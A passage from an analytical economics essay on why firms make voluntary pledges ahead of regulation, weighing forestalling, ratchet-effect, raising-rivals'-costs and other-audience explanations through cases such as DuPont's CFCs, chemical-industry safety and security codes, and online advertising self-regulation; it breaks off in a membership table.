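Ambec and Coria compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 untaxed ones from 1980 to 2012. The authorities revised 60 percent of the limits on taxed boilers and 41 percent of the others. The first revision was stricter for taxed boilers than for untaxed ones by about 14 milligrams per megajoule of energy, or about 40 percent, after controlling for size, sector, county and year. This difference disappears across all revisions, perhaps because the authorities later asked owners of untaxed boilers to use the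 same methods. In an earlier version of the study, Ambec and Coria (2020), average limits also fell more for taxed boilers, from 193 milligrams before 1992 to 101 afterwards, compared with a fall from 165 to 114 for untaxed ones.

The comparison among taxed boilers fits the ratchet effect more closely. Boilers that beat their limits by more than the median were more likely to get a new limit the next year. For those already running when the tax began, the new limit was also stricter, by about 17 milligrams. Among all taxed boilers, the difference in strictness was half as large and could be due to chance.

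Some of these revisions may have happened because firms changed their plants. Firms must apply for a new licence when they make large changes, such as converting a boiler to another fuel, and the tax gave them a reason to do so. The authorities also did not always respond to progress with tougher demands. Among the older boilers, those that already had equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides got revisions that were milder by about 15 milligrams, although the estimate is imprecise. Ambec and Coria suggest that officials may have wanted to reward the investment.

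The study is fair evidence that regulators use what they learn from a firm's performance, but not that firms hold back. In the theoretical part of the paper, some low-cost firms stop at the legal limit and pay more tax than they need to, because a looser limit later is worth more to them. Ambec and Coria did not look for such firms in the data, and some owners cut more than they had to despite the risk.

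The licence applications could be used to test this view. Applicants can propose their own limits, which may then bind them. If they regularly proposed limits far above what their boilers went on to emit, that would suggest they were protecting themselves.

### Vague wording as protection

A firm that fears a law that would hold it to its own pledge can still do everything its engineers planned and describe that work vaguely in the pledge, whereas a Soviet manager who wanted a low target had to make fewer goods. The table compares the firm's options using invented numbers, with a penalty of 60 for a proven breach.

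| Pledge | Goodwill | Chance of a proven breach | Expected penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious and specific | 10 | 20% | 12 | −2 |
| Modest and specific | 4 | 2% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ambitious but vague | 7 | 2% | 1.2 | 5.8 |

If a vague text is as safe as a low target, the firm should choose the vague text because it keeps more goodwill. Only careful readers will be disappointed by it, whereas everyone who reads a low number will be. The heater company could promise "effective protection" and still build every heater to shut off within 30 seconds.

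Vagueness protects a firm less well from a law that copies pledges. If the pledge contains no number, legislators will look for one elsewhere, perhaps at the best product on the market. A modest number gives them something to adopt, so a firm that fears copying may prefer a pledge that is precise and undemanding. Vague wording reveals less about costs than a hard target, so it may keep a low-cost firm from standing out, but only until officials can measure its performance directly, as they could with the taxed boilers.

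### Where the argument could fail

The case for holding back assumes that the firm knows more than officials about what it can afford, and that officials will treat the pledge as evidence of this and cannot bind themselves to ignore it. But governments can sometimes partly bind themselves. Lyon describes the Bush administration's promise to credit firms for early cuts in greenhouse gases if mandatory limits ever followed, which gave some firms a reason to act early and even to want the limits.

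For this view to hold, the stricter law must also hurt the firm on balance, which isn't true of every leader. In Steven Puller's model of innovation under regulation, a firm can gain from a tougher standard because it raises rivals' costs. The people who write the pledge must also be thinking about a future law, which is far from certain if the marketing department drafts it.

Competition may weaken the ratchet effect too. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments on workers who might hold back because employers respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. The effect was substantial without labour market competition but nearly vanished when competition was introduced. A productive worker can leave an employer who raises the target, but a company can't easily find another national regulator, so the result does not carry over directly.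 A company that makes a modest pledge may still lose customers to its rivals, however.

De Bettignies, Liu and Robinson (2020), in *Nothing but the Truth?*, point out that firms have an incentive to exaggerate their social responsibility when nobody can verify what they say. Readers who know this will discount a vague pledge. If the vague pledge's goodwill in the table fell from 7 to 3, the modest but specific pledge would be the better choice.

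The most serious difficulty with this view is that a weak or vague pledge may fail to prevent a law. Suppose the law would cost the firm 20 after a modest pledge and 45 after an ambitious one, and that its chance of passing is 0.6 either way. The expected cost is 12 with the modest pledge. With the ambitious one it is 27, or 17 after subtracting 10 for goodwill, so the firm should hold back. But if the ambitious pledge halves the chance of a law, its expected cost falls to 13.5, or 3.5 after goodwill, and the firm should make that pledge. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments suggest that even modest pledges reduce support for stricter laws, which makes holding back safer than it might seem. However, most of those pledges were specific, so the experiments provide little evidence about vague ones.

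The timing of pledges can help separate holding back from forestalling, but only at some stages of a bill. A lull in pledges when a bill has even odds of passing fits both views. When a law is almost certain but legislators have not settled its text, firms that are forestalling should make a late burst of effort, while firms that are holding back should make their weakest pledges. After a bill fails, firms that were forestalling should let their pledges lapse, and those that were holding back should promise more.

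## The view that leading firms pledge in order to be copied into law

On this view, the leading firm in an industry promises a lot, and starts keeping the promise early, because it hopes legislators will make everyone else do the same. Other firms hold back because they expect a stricter law to cost them money, but the leading firm can benefit from such a law if it costs competitors enough more.

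### Raising rivals' costs

Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The predator loses money now in return for uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to take that loss. Its rivals quickly cut their output, so it can charge more or sell more even if none of them leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

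They worked out when this raises the profits of a dominant firm surrounded by many small ones. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of making one more unit, the market price rises by some fraction of that increase. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than the price does. The fraction is larger when buyers can't easily do without the product, and it falls to zero if they would all stop buying at any higher price.

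*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) gives a simpler formula for a market with two firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price *P* = *a* − *bQ* falls in a straight line as total output *Q* grows. The first firm's profit is (*a* − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂)²/9*b*, where *c*₁ is its own cost per unit and *c*₂ is its rival's. The table applies the formula with *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and invented costs.

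| Situation | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law, both use the old technology | 20 | 20 | 711 | 711 |
| Leader adopts a cleaner technology alone | 22 | 20 | 642 | 747 |
| Law makes both adopt it | 22 | 30 | 822 | 427 |
| Law raises both firms' costs to the same level | 30 | 30 | 544 | 544 |

The leader's own cost has twice the weight of its rival's in the formula, so a law helps the leader only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as the leader's. This threshold is lower when there are more rivals. In the same kind of market with five firms, the other four firms' costs need to rise on average by more than 1.25 times as much as the leader's.

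An incumbent can also gain without any cost advantage if the law keeps a newcomer out. Denicolò (2008) works through such a case in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*. With the demand used in the table, a monopolist with a unit cost of 46 earns 729, more than the 711 it would earn by sharing the market at a unit cost of 20. The incumbent would therefore accept a law that more than doubled its unit cost if a newcomer could then no longer recover its setup costs.

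### Showing officials that compliance is cheap

A leading firm that would profit from a law still has to persuade the government to pass it. In Denicolò's main model, the government wants to require a cleaner technology only if the technology is cheap, but only the firms know its cost. Officials initially think it is probably too expensive to require. In the first of two periods, the leader can adopt it anyway. Officials see whether it does, revise their estimate of the cost, and decide whether to make the technology compulsory in the second period.

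With the numbers in the table, the leader loses 69 in the first period by adopting early and gains 111 in the second from the law. If the two periods count equally, the leader does better by adopting early.

Officials can rely on this signal only if the leader would not have sent it when the technology was expensive. The potential imitator in the model is therefore the leader with expensive technology, not its rival. Suppose the technology adds 6 to the leader's unit cost and 14 to the rival's. A law would still raise the leader's profit from 711 to 747, but adopting early would cut its first-period profit from 711 to 514, so it would give up 197 to gain 36. When the technology is expensive, imitation is unprofitable if the discounted gain from the law is smaller than the profit the firm gives up by adopting early.

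In this example, imitation would be profitable only if the second period counted about 5.5 times as much as the first. It might count that much if the law lasts for decades. The leader may then sometimes adopt the technology even when it is expensive, and the government may impose a law that does more harm than good.

In the model, the leader profits from the law whether the technology is cheap or expensive, so it would announce that compliance is cheap in either case, and officials would learn nothing from the announcement. Officials can learn from a pledge only if it costs the firm something before there is a law, for example because the firm has already started to keep it.

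If the expensive technology added 10 to the leader's unit cost and 18 to the rival's, however, the leader would earn 676 under a law, less than it earns without one. It would then call for a law only if the technology were cheap, so officials could infer the low cost from its support.

Denicolò considers the conditions for signalling restrictive. Officials must be sceptical enough to do nothing without the signal, because a leading firm that expects them to act anyway has no reason to spend the 69. They must also be willing to change their minds.

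### The two opposed terms in Puller's model

In Puller's model, everybody knows what it costs to meet a standard, but firms can lower that cost through research. The regulator first announces a standard, and the firms invest in making it cheaper to meet. The regulator then looks at the results and revises the standard, because it cannot bind itself to the first one. Finally, the firms compete for customers.

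A firm deciding how much research to do weighs two opposed effects of a stricter standard. It loses profit because the standard raises its own costs (the ratchet term), and it gains profit because the standard raises its rivals' costs (the rivals' cost term). The firm does more research than it would under a standard that never changed if the rivals' cost term is larger, and less if the ratchet term is larger.

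A monopolist has no rivals, so only the ratchet term applies. In Puller's numerical example, the monopolist does no research when the regulator can't commit to a standard, and the regulator achieves 83 percent of the possible welfare improvement, compared with 98 percent with commitment. With two identical firms, the regulator achieves 99 percent without commitment and 100 percent with it. The two firms still do slightly less research when the regulator can't commit, so competition nearly cancels the ratchet effect.

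A reversal requires a leader with a substantial cost advantage. If the advantage is small, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the rival competitive, and the leader gains little from further research. If the advantage is larger, the leader invests heavily and the regulator accepts a standard that drives the rival out. If the advantage is larger still, the regulator gives up on regulating. Puller warns that these results depend on the equations he chose, so the thresholds mean little.

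The leader must also keep its technology to itself. In the example, both firms stop doing research when 80 percent of what each learns reaches the other. A company that publishes its methods along with its pledge may give away the advantage that made the law attractive.

### Whirlpool's refrigerators

Puller's examples are of firms that developed a technology and then supported a rule requiring it. He writes that Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and lobbied for stronger regulation to gain an advantage. His evidence for the motive is a remark by a vice-president of Maytag, a competitor, that Whirlpool believed regulations "can be used to their competitive advantage". A competitor might well say this whether or not it was true.

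Whirlpool's later conduct is somewhat better evidence. In 1997 the US Department of Energy issued a standard that cut refrigerators' energy use by up to 30 percent from July 2001. Diversified Refrigeration, a small manufacturer that had lost engineers, got a six-month exemption for up to 1,600 refrigerators a month. According to the department's *Decision and Order* (2001), Whirlpool appealed unsuccessfully to have the exemption withdrawn or tightened, partly to "mitigate competitive harm to Whirlpool and other manufacturers".

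In its appeal, Whirlpool tried to use the standard against a slower rival, but that does not show it had wanted the standard for that purpose. Any company that had paid to comply would resent an exemption for one that hadn't. General Electric made a similar objection when Amana, another manufacturer, asked for a looser limit, according to the Department of Energy's *Decision and Order* (1999). Two years later, General Electric supported the exemption for Diversified, whose refrigerators it bought.

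The company's own account is more direct, though it concerns a voluntary label. Whirlpool (2008) said it had played "a leading role" in setting the standards for Energy Star, the federal energy-efficiency label. The claim comes from a press release welcoming the label's removal from some competitors' refrigerators, where the company had reason to exaggerate its influence.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

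DuPont is a better test because researchers talked to its officials. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which went into refrigerators and aerosol cans until scientists found that they damage the ozone layer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the company's position from 1974 onwards.

In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and at the time it was asking Congress to delay regulation for two or three years. In the early 1980s, as the threat of regulation receded, it stopped funding its research on substitutes. A company that wanted its pledge copied into law would have kept that research going, so the pledge looks much more like an attempt to forestall regulation.

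In September 1986, a year after British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont changed its position and supported international limits on CFCs. CFCs were by then barely profitable. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and its research skills gave it an advantage in making them, but customers would not switch while CFCs were available. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont supported limits because it expected a significant competitive advantage. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that companies in his industry earn their money when a product is new and again when it is on its way out.

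These statements carry some weight because they contradict the company's official explanation that it had simply followed the science. But profit from substitutes was only one motive. In 1986 DuPont was also seeking an international law to forestall a stricter American one. A DuPont manager and the director of the industry's lobbying group thought that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont preferred the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that halved CFC production by 2000. It wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, while the Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten.

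DuPont did not follow a steady plan either. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told senators that the science did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical Greenpeace report. Later that month, after a scientific panel found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", a statement collected by the Cry Wolf Project. By 1991 its executives were urging the EPA to move faster.

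Accounts also differ on whether DuPont broke with its industry in 1986. Denicolò writes that it had left the producers' alliance by the mid-1980s and begun lobbying for tighter rules. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont waited for the alliance to announce its own change of position. Their version is more detailed and suggests that the large producers expected to gain together, at the expense of smaller producers and those in developing countries.

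A company that invites legislators to copy its position can't control what else they put in the law, and this law went further than DuPont wanted. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics manufacturers also switched to water-based cleaning instead of buying DuPont's new chemicals.

### California gasoline

Of all these cases, California's gasoline rules of the early 1990s provide the strongest evidence that a firm wanted the state to copy it. Arco, the largest refiner in Denicolò's account, first showed that it could make a cleaner gasoline and then openly asked the state to consider it as the basis for its standard, while the refiners' trade association opposed the rules.

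Unocal, another refiner, told the state in June 1991 that changing certain properties of gasoline would reduce emissions at fairly low cost. The state adopted a standard that November. Unocal had not disclosed that it had applied for a patent that overlapped with the new rules, and courts later ruled that it could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed the patent. The FTC alleged in 2003 that Unocal officials had discussed internally how to use their research to get such a standard. If so, Unocal already intended to raise its rivals' costs when no rule yet existed. But it made no public promise, and its plan depended on keeping the patent application secret.

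### Other reasons to want a law

A firm may also want a law because it is already keeping a promise that its competitors ignore. Suppose the promise adds 5 to its unit cost. With the demand used earlier, it earns 544 while its rival ignores the promise and 625 if a law binds both, even though the law gives it no cost advantage. It would earn 711 if neither firm had to keep the promise, so it wants the law to stop its rival from free riding rather than to profit from regulation.

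DuPont also had a motive to want its foreign competitors bound by the same rules. It and other US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American restrictions on aerosols in the 1970s, while European producers continued as before. NRDC, an environmental group that had sued the EPA over CFCs, recalls in *Clean Air Warrior* that without a treaty, American companies would have been the only ones barred from using them.

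Companies usually describe this motive as wanting a "level playing field", but the phrase is poor evidence of it. Amana used the phrase to argue for a weaker refrigerator standard. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, asked the EPA to help it secure a "level playing field" against much smaller makers of natural coolants.

A national firm may prefer one rule, even a strict one, to many different ones. Hoyt (2006), Whirlpool's director of government relations, wrote to the Department of Energy to oppose California's request to depart from federal appliance standards. The cost of making different products for different states explains this better than a wish to burden rivals, unless California's terms gave Whirlpool no advantage over them. AHAM, the appliance makers' trade association, also credits its members with helping to establish the federal programme.

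One can tell these motives apart by looking at which laws a firm would accept. A firm worried about free riders should be satisfied once the law requires every firm to do what it already does. A firm that wants uniform rules should accept a weaker national law if that law overrides state laws. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs should reject such a law and oppose exemptions for slower competitors. Public support for a law is not enough to distinguish the motives. For example, OpenAI's 2026 call for a stronger California law could fit any of the three.

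### Leaders that hold back and leaders that lobby

The ratchet view and this one predict opposite behavior from the firm with the lowest compliance costs. If the ratchet effect dominates, that firm promises less than it could and lobbies against codification. If raising rivals' costs dominates, it promises more than its competitors, starts early and lobbies for codification. It should also write its pledge with precise numbers and test methods that a legislator can copy and that its rivals will find expensive. A vague pledge from a firm that says it wants regulation is therefore evidence against this view.

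Lobbying also distinguishes this view from forestalling. A firm that pledges to forestall a law would prefer that the law never pass, whereas a leader that wants to be copied has paid to comply early and needs the law to recover that money. In both cases, the firm may drop an expensive promise once a law has no chance of passing.

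## The view that pledges serve other audiences, tested on chemicals

In the forestalling, ratchet and rivals' costs explanations, a firm writes its pledge with legislators in mind. It may instead be writing for its customers, insurers, staff and the people who live beside its plant. On this view, the law comes later, often after an explosion, and legislators use the industry's text because it is the most complete one available.

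The chemical industry suits this view well. Its plants are dangerous and often stand next to towns. Insurers already impose safety standards. Corbett (1990), in *Proposed OSHA Safety Regs Target Process Plant Procedures*, reported that most American plants processing oil and gas followed the engineers' code for pressure vessels because state law or their insurance required it. A disaster at one company also hurts the rest, and Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A trade association therefore has reason to police its members' safety even if no legislator is paying attention.

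If firms write for these audiences, their pledges should mainly cover what neighbours, insurers and staff notice, and should change little as bills advance or fail. The pledges may still be vague, but only because few neighbours would read details such as test methods.

An industry can expect a disaster even when each of its plants is unlikely to have one. Suppose an industry has 200 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster in any year. Over five years, the manager of one plant faces a risk of about 0.5 percent and may never think about the law that would follow. The trade association faces a 63 percent chance that at least one plant will have a disaster over the same period. If disasters lead to laws, the association can expect a law without knowing which plant will cause it.

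### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. Canada's chemical producers introduced Responsible Care soon afterwards, and the American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version at the end of the decade. Managers from member companies drafted the American codes, which covered subjects including process safety, pollution and emergency planning with local communities. Companies had to sign up to stay in the association, but they assessed their own progress and reported it in confidence.

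Most accounts of the code's purpose mention the public. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, says the code's aims included building the industry's credibility and involving the community, as well as reducing accidents and pollution. Nash attributes the American code to the public's negative view of the industry. She observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that "citizens and government" see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

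Government is one of the audiences in her account, and it was one for the association too. According to Lenox, the association itself said it aimed to avoid costly government intervention, which is the aim Lyon listed. Basta, who admires Responsible Care, mentions the argument that it began as a way to head off "an avalanche of regulation". An industry has little to gain by admitting such an aim, so the association's admission is better evidence than its statements about credibility. It rules out the strongest form of the other-audiences view, in which the drafters never thought about the law.

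The threat of law is a weaker explanation for the code's spread abroad. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who describe the code as an attempt to change corporate culture. The governments of those countries were probably not all threatening similar laws. The industry's shared reputation explains the spread better, because a disaster in one country can damage that reputation in all the others. But multinational companies may also have carried a code written for American politics to their foreign plants.

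The association's interest in the public seems to have had limits. It abolished the programme's panel of outside advisers, the Public Advisory Panel, in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006. *Environmental Ethics*, a critical personal account, takes this as a sign of the industry's "tepid commitment".

### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 1,500 chemical companies and found that members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because firms can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

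Firms that join may differ from firms that don't in ways that affect their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Like Maxwell and colleagues in their study of conservation groups, they used predicted instead of actual membership. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year.

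The same economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. Here they predicted membership from the pressure that pollution regulators put on each firm, assuming that this pressure affects accidents only through membership. That assumption is debatable, because a firm under pressure over its emissions may overhaul its valves and pipes, which would also prevent accidents.

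If both estimates are right, members worked harder to prevent explosions than to cut emissions. That fits the other-audiences view fairly well. An explosion kills workers, costs insurers money and gets news coverage, whereas neighbours have to look up a factory's routine emissions in a government database. Forestalling explains the pollution result poorly, because in the forestalling models firms must actually clean up to deter campaigners from mobilising. It could explain the accident result, since a federal safety rule was on its way when the programme began. But that rule took effect in 1992 and the data run to 2001, so for most of the period firms no longer had a first rule to forestall.

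Outside critics also changed the programme. King said effective schemes rely on impartial checks, together with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report crediting his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the programme's reform. From 2005 every member had to get independent certification.

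### The process safety rule

Besides Responsible Care, the industry responded to Bhopal with a series of texts on process safety management, the routines that keep dangerous chemicals inside their pipes and tanks. They include studying what could go wrong, training operators and reviewing every change to the equipment. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) made these routines compulsory.

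Contemporaries saw the rule as a response to accidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported that the agency had begun its work because of an October 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, which killed 24 people by OSHA's count. But OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) traces the work back to Bhopal, after which the agency investigated American users of the gas released there and found that its standards did not address large releases. After a leak in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people in August 1985, OSHA inspected a sample of chemical plants and concluded that it needed to look at how companies managed their processes as well as at their equipment.

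The industry's text also came before the Phillips explosion. In December 1988 Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), a consulting group that worked for large employers, gave OSHA recommendations on managing these hazards. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published its own guidance, Recommended Practice 750. *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared* (Ozog and Stickles, 1991) traces both the API guidance and OSHA's proposed rule of July 1990 to the ORC report. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue a rule with 14 required elements.

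The explosion may have sped up the rule, but much of the rule's structure already existed. ORC clearly foresaw a rule, because it was recommending one. But its report was a proposal to a regulator and bound nobody. The API guidance is closer to a pledge. Marathon Oil told OSHA that it had "accepted voluntarily" the major effort of implementing it. Since the guidance drew on a report that OSHA already had, its drafters very probably knew that a federal rule might follow. New Jersey, Delaware and California had also passed laws on the subject.

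The table compares what the industry wrote or asked for with what OSHA proposed and finally required.

| Subject | Industry text or request | OSHA's proposal, 1990 | Final rule, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flammable materials count | API guidance: enough to release more than 5 tons of vapour within minutes in a credible failure | 10,000 pounds (5 tons) on site, whether or not it would all vaporise | Same as the proposal |
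| Refresher training | API guidance: every three years | Every year | At least every three years |
| Audits | API guidance: every three to five years | Every three years | Every three years |
| Time to finish the first hazard studies | API request: seven years | No period stated | Five years, in yearly stages |
| Recommendations from hazard studies | Many companies: freedom to reject them | Employers must carry them out | Employers must resolve each one and record how |
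| Contractors | API guidance: no specific section | Plant owners warn contractors of hazards and ensure that their workers have training | Contractors train their workers; plant owners also check contractors' safety records and log their injuries |

OSHA also borrowed wording. It took its definition of a "catastrophic release" from ORC but left out danger beyond the workplace because it had no authority there. For old plants that had lost their technical records, it replaced its own 1980 cut-off date with language based on the API guidance. Congress also added a duty to consult workers. OSHA made employers write a plan for this, but it rejected union requests, opposed by many companies, for a guaranteed seat on the teams that study hazards.

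### What the safety record shows

The API guidance does not look like a case of pledging less. BP estimated that one refinery would need more than 50,000 hours of work to start following it and another 22,700 to keep following it. Ozog and Stickles, who advised refineries on the guidance, usually found that it took about half as much effort, but they also found that regular hazard studies of existing plants were rare. They thought a plant that applied the guidance throughout would come close to complying with OSHA's proposal.

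The chemical workers' union told OSHA the opposite, that the rule would make the industry do "no more than it does now". That is hard to accept for the rule as a whole, because OSHA's consultants found no affected industry in full compliance, and OSHA estimated the gross cost at $863.5 million a year for the first five years. The union's claim is more plausible for training, because OSHA left the content and the number of hours largely to employers.

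OSHA once used the industry's voluntary work as a reason to be stricter. API wanted seven years for the first hazard studies because there were too few experienced people to do them. OSHA allowed five, partly because companies were already making "concentrated efforts" to follow the API guidance and similar work by the chemical association. Regulators would be expected to reason this way if the ratchet view were right, but the effect was small, since two oil companies, Phillips and Sun, had themselves asked for five years. On refresher training, OSHA moved to API's less strict interval, so the written industry standard helped companies at least as much as it hurt them. Nothing in the record suggests that API's drafters had asked less of companies in 1990 because they feared such a response.

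Vague wording is easier to find. The API guidance applied where a "credible" failure could cause a large release, but it did not define which failures were credible. OSHA objected that employers and inspectors would be left arguing over assumptions, and it based coverage on the weight of material instead. API agreed that using weight was simpler but wanted to count only the part that would vaporise, since most of a crude oil spill stays liquid. Elsewhere, OSHA chose "performance language", which sets a goal and lets the employer choose the method. The chemical association praised this, while the steelworkers' union called the approach to training "voluntary and self-regulatory". But OSHA had itself recommended performance language in a report on its plant inspections, arguing that detailed specifications would freeze technology, so the industry did not invent the idea to weaken the rule.

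The rule also appears to have suited large companies. Makers of speciality chemicals, who change their products and equipment from week to week, asked OSHA for a lighter form of hazard study or a separate rule. The chemical association opposed exempting such plants and said its members had extensive experience with them. The White House budget office warned that the rule might harm competition by burdening small employers. OSHA estimated that if companies could pass on none of the cost, profits would fall by an average of 1.1 percent at large establishments and 3.2 percent at small ones.

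ORC asked for stricter terms. It wanted the contractor section "considerably strengthened", and it opposed letting plants skip the permit for welding and similar work when a supervisor was present. OSHA agreed on both points. Large employers that already had permit systems had little to lose from these changes. But unions wanted them too, and a tank of chlorine is as dangerous at a small plant as at a large one. Corbett also reported that larger firms generally complied more with the proposed requirements, but that the gap was not substantial in many industries. Large companies may have been comfortable with the rule without having designed it to hurt anyone.

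The fourth view is therefore partly right about the timing but mostly wrong about the drafting. Accidents gave officials and Congress a reason to act, but the industry's most influential text was written for a regulator.

### The security code

The association's next important code followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. That autumn Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill requiring chemical plants to assess how an attacker might cause a release and to reduce the danger, where practicable by switching to safer processes. A waterworks that replaces chlorine gas with liquid bleach, for example, no longer stores a poison gas that an attacker could release.

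In June 2002, while the bill was before a Senate committee, the association adopted a Security Code. Members had to rank their sites by risk, assess their weaknesses, improve their defences and let outsiders verify the improvements. When the Duke Chronicle reported on Lenox's research that year, this "mandatory security program with third-party verification" was cited in defence of the programme. The committee approved the bill unanimously in July, but the industry lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted on it.

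It is much easier here than in most cases to show that the association foresaw legislation, because it was fighting a specific bill when it adopted the code, and the code addressed the same danger. Neighbours and insurers were also frightened, and their fear may have been reason enough to write a code, but it cannot explain why the association lobbied against the bill.

The code was vague about safer processes. It told companies to take them into account when choosing security measures, so a plant could consider replacing its chlorine, decide against it and still comply. The provisions on assessments and physical security, by contrast, had deadlines and outside checks. This difference is what one would expect if the association feared that Congress might copy the code, since switching to safer processes could have cost its members the most. Caution also made sense on engineering grounds,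 because replacing one chemical can move the danger elsewhere, for instance by requiring more deliveries by rail, and engineers had no agreed way to measure whether a process was safer overall.

The code bound only the association's members. Basta complained that security measures in other industries seemed to be voluntary. Members were paying for protection that competitors could skip, and the association came to support a federal law that would cover nonmembers too. A wish to end this free riding explains the change at least as well as a plan to burden rivals.

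In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to regulate high-risk plants, and the department issued its rules in April 2007. Plants had to assess their weaknesses and submit a security plan, much as the code required. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure, so officials could not insist on a safer process. They could also accept a security programme written by a private body if it met the law's requirements, which was close to a safe harbour.

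The industry thus avoided the stricter law and got one that resembled its own code. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, modest pledges reduced people's support for much tougher rules, which suggests how this can happen. But the association could hardly have known in 2002 what Congress would pass four years later. The record shows that it foresaw the bill it opposed, but offers only weak evidence that it wrote the code as a model for the law it eventually got. The code also shows little sign of favouring established firms, except that the costs of assessment and verification weigh more heavily on small ones.

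Congress let the federal programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate. Officials could no longer inspect plants, enforce security plans or check staff against the terrorist watchlist. The association kept its Security Code as a condition of membership and lobbied Congress to bring the programme back.

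Companies that had pledged only to keep the law away would have welcomed the lapse. Association members' support for restoring the programme fits a wish to make companies outside the association pay for security too. Their decision to keep the code fits the view that pledges serve other audiences, since neighbours, insurers and staff still had reason to care about an attack. A better test would be whether plants outside the association cut their security while members maintained theirs, but the lapse also ended the federal inspections that could have shown this.

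## Online advertising: what happens to pledges as the threat of law rises and falls

The chemical association kept its Security Code after the federal programme lapsed, but that is a single case. In American online advertising, the threat of law has risen and fallen more than once. A federal privacy law looked possible in 2000, became unlikely, then looked possible again from 2007. It never passed, but 19 states later passed privacy laws of their own. If firms make pledges to prevent legislation, those pledges should expand when the threat rises and lapse when it fades.

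The dispute is about advertising networks tracking people across websites. A network shows advertisements on many unrelated sites. When someone opens one of these sites, the network puts a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, on that person's computer, and can then recognise the number on all its other sites. In an example the FTC gave in 2000, a man looks at golf bags on one site and searches for Hawaii on another. A week later, his favourite news site shows him an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii.

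### The code of 2000

In spring 1999 the FTC invited the advertising networks to discuss self-regulation, and that November they announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). They had good reason to expect a law. In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue a report recommending online privacy legislation, and the networks' agreement is dated 10 July. Dixon (2007), in a critical World Privacy Forum report, *The Network Advertising Initiative*, recounts that privacy groups had no part in the talks until seven senators intervened. On 19 July some of the groups saw a mock-up of the agreement but could not keep it.

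Under the code, a network could track people whose names it did not know, unless they opted out. It had to give people prominent notice and a choice before linking their names to their future browsing, and it needed their consent before linking their names to browsing it had already recorded. It could not target advertisements using identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters, sexual behaviour or sexual orientation. People opted out by downloading another cookie, which signalled that the networks should not profile them.

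The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the code but still asked Congress for a law. NAI members had more than 90 percent of the network advertising business by revenue, but only a law could bind the other firms, new entrants, and members that dropped out. Swindle (2000), the one commissioner to dissent outright, wanted to give self-regulation a chance, but he had also opposed legislation in May. The FTC voted 4 to 1 to issue the July report, a wider margin than in May, so the pledge does not seem to have weakened its support for a law, though Congress did not pass one.

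### Who stayed after the threat receded

Dixon reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived copies of its website. Associate members, a category the NAI created in 2002, did not have to follow the code.

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | 0 |
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
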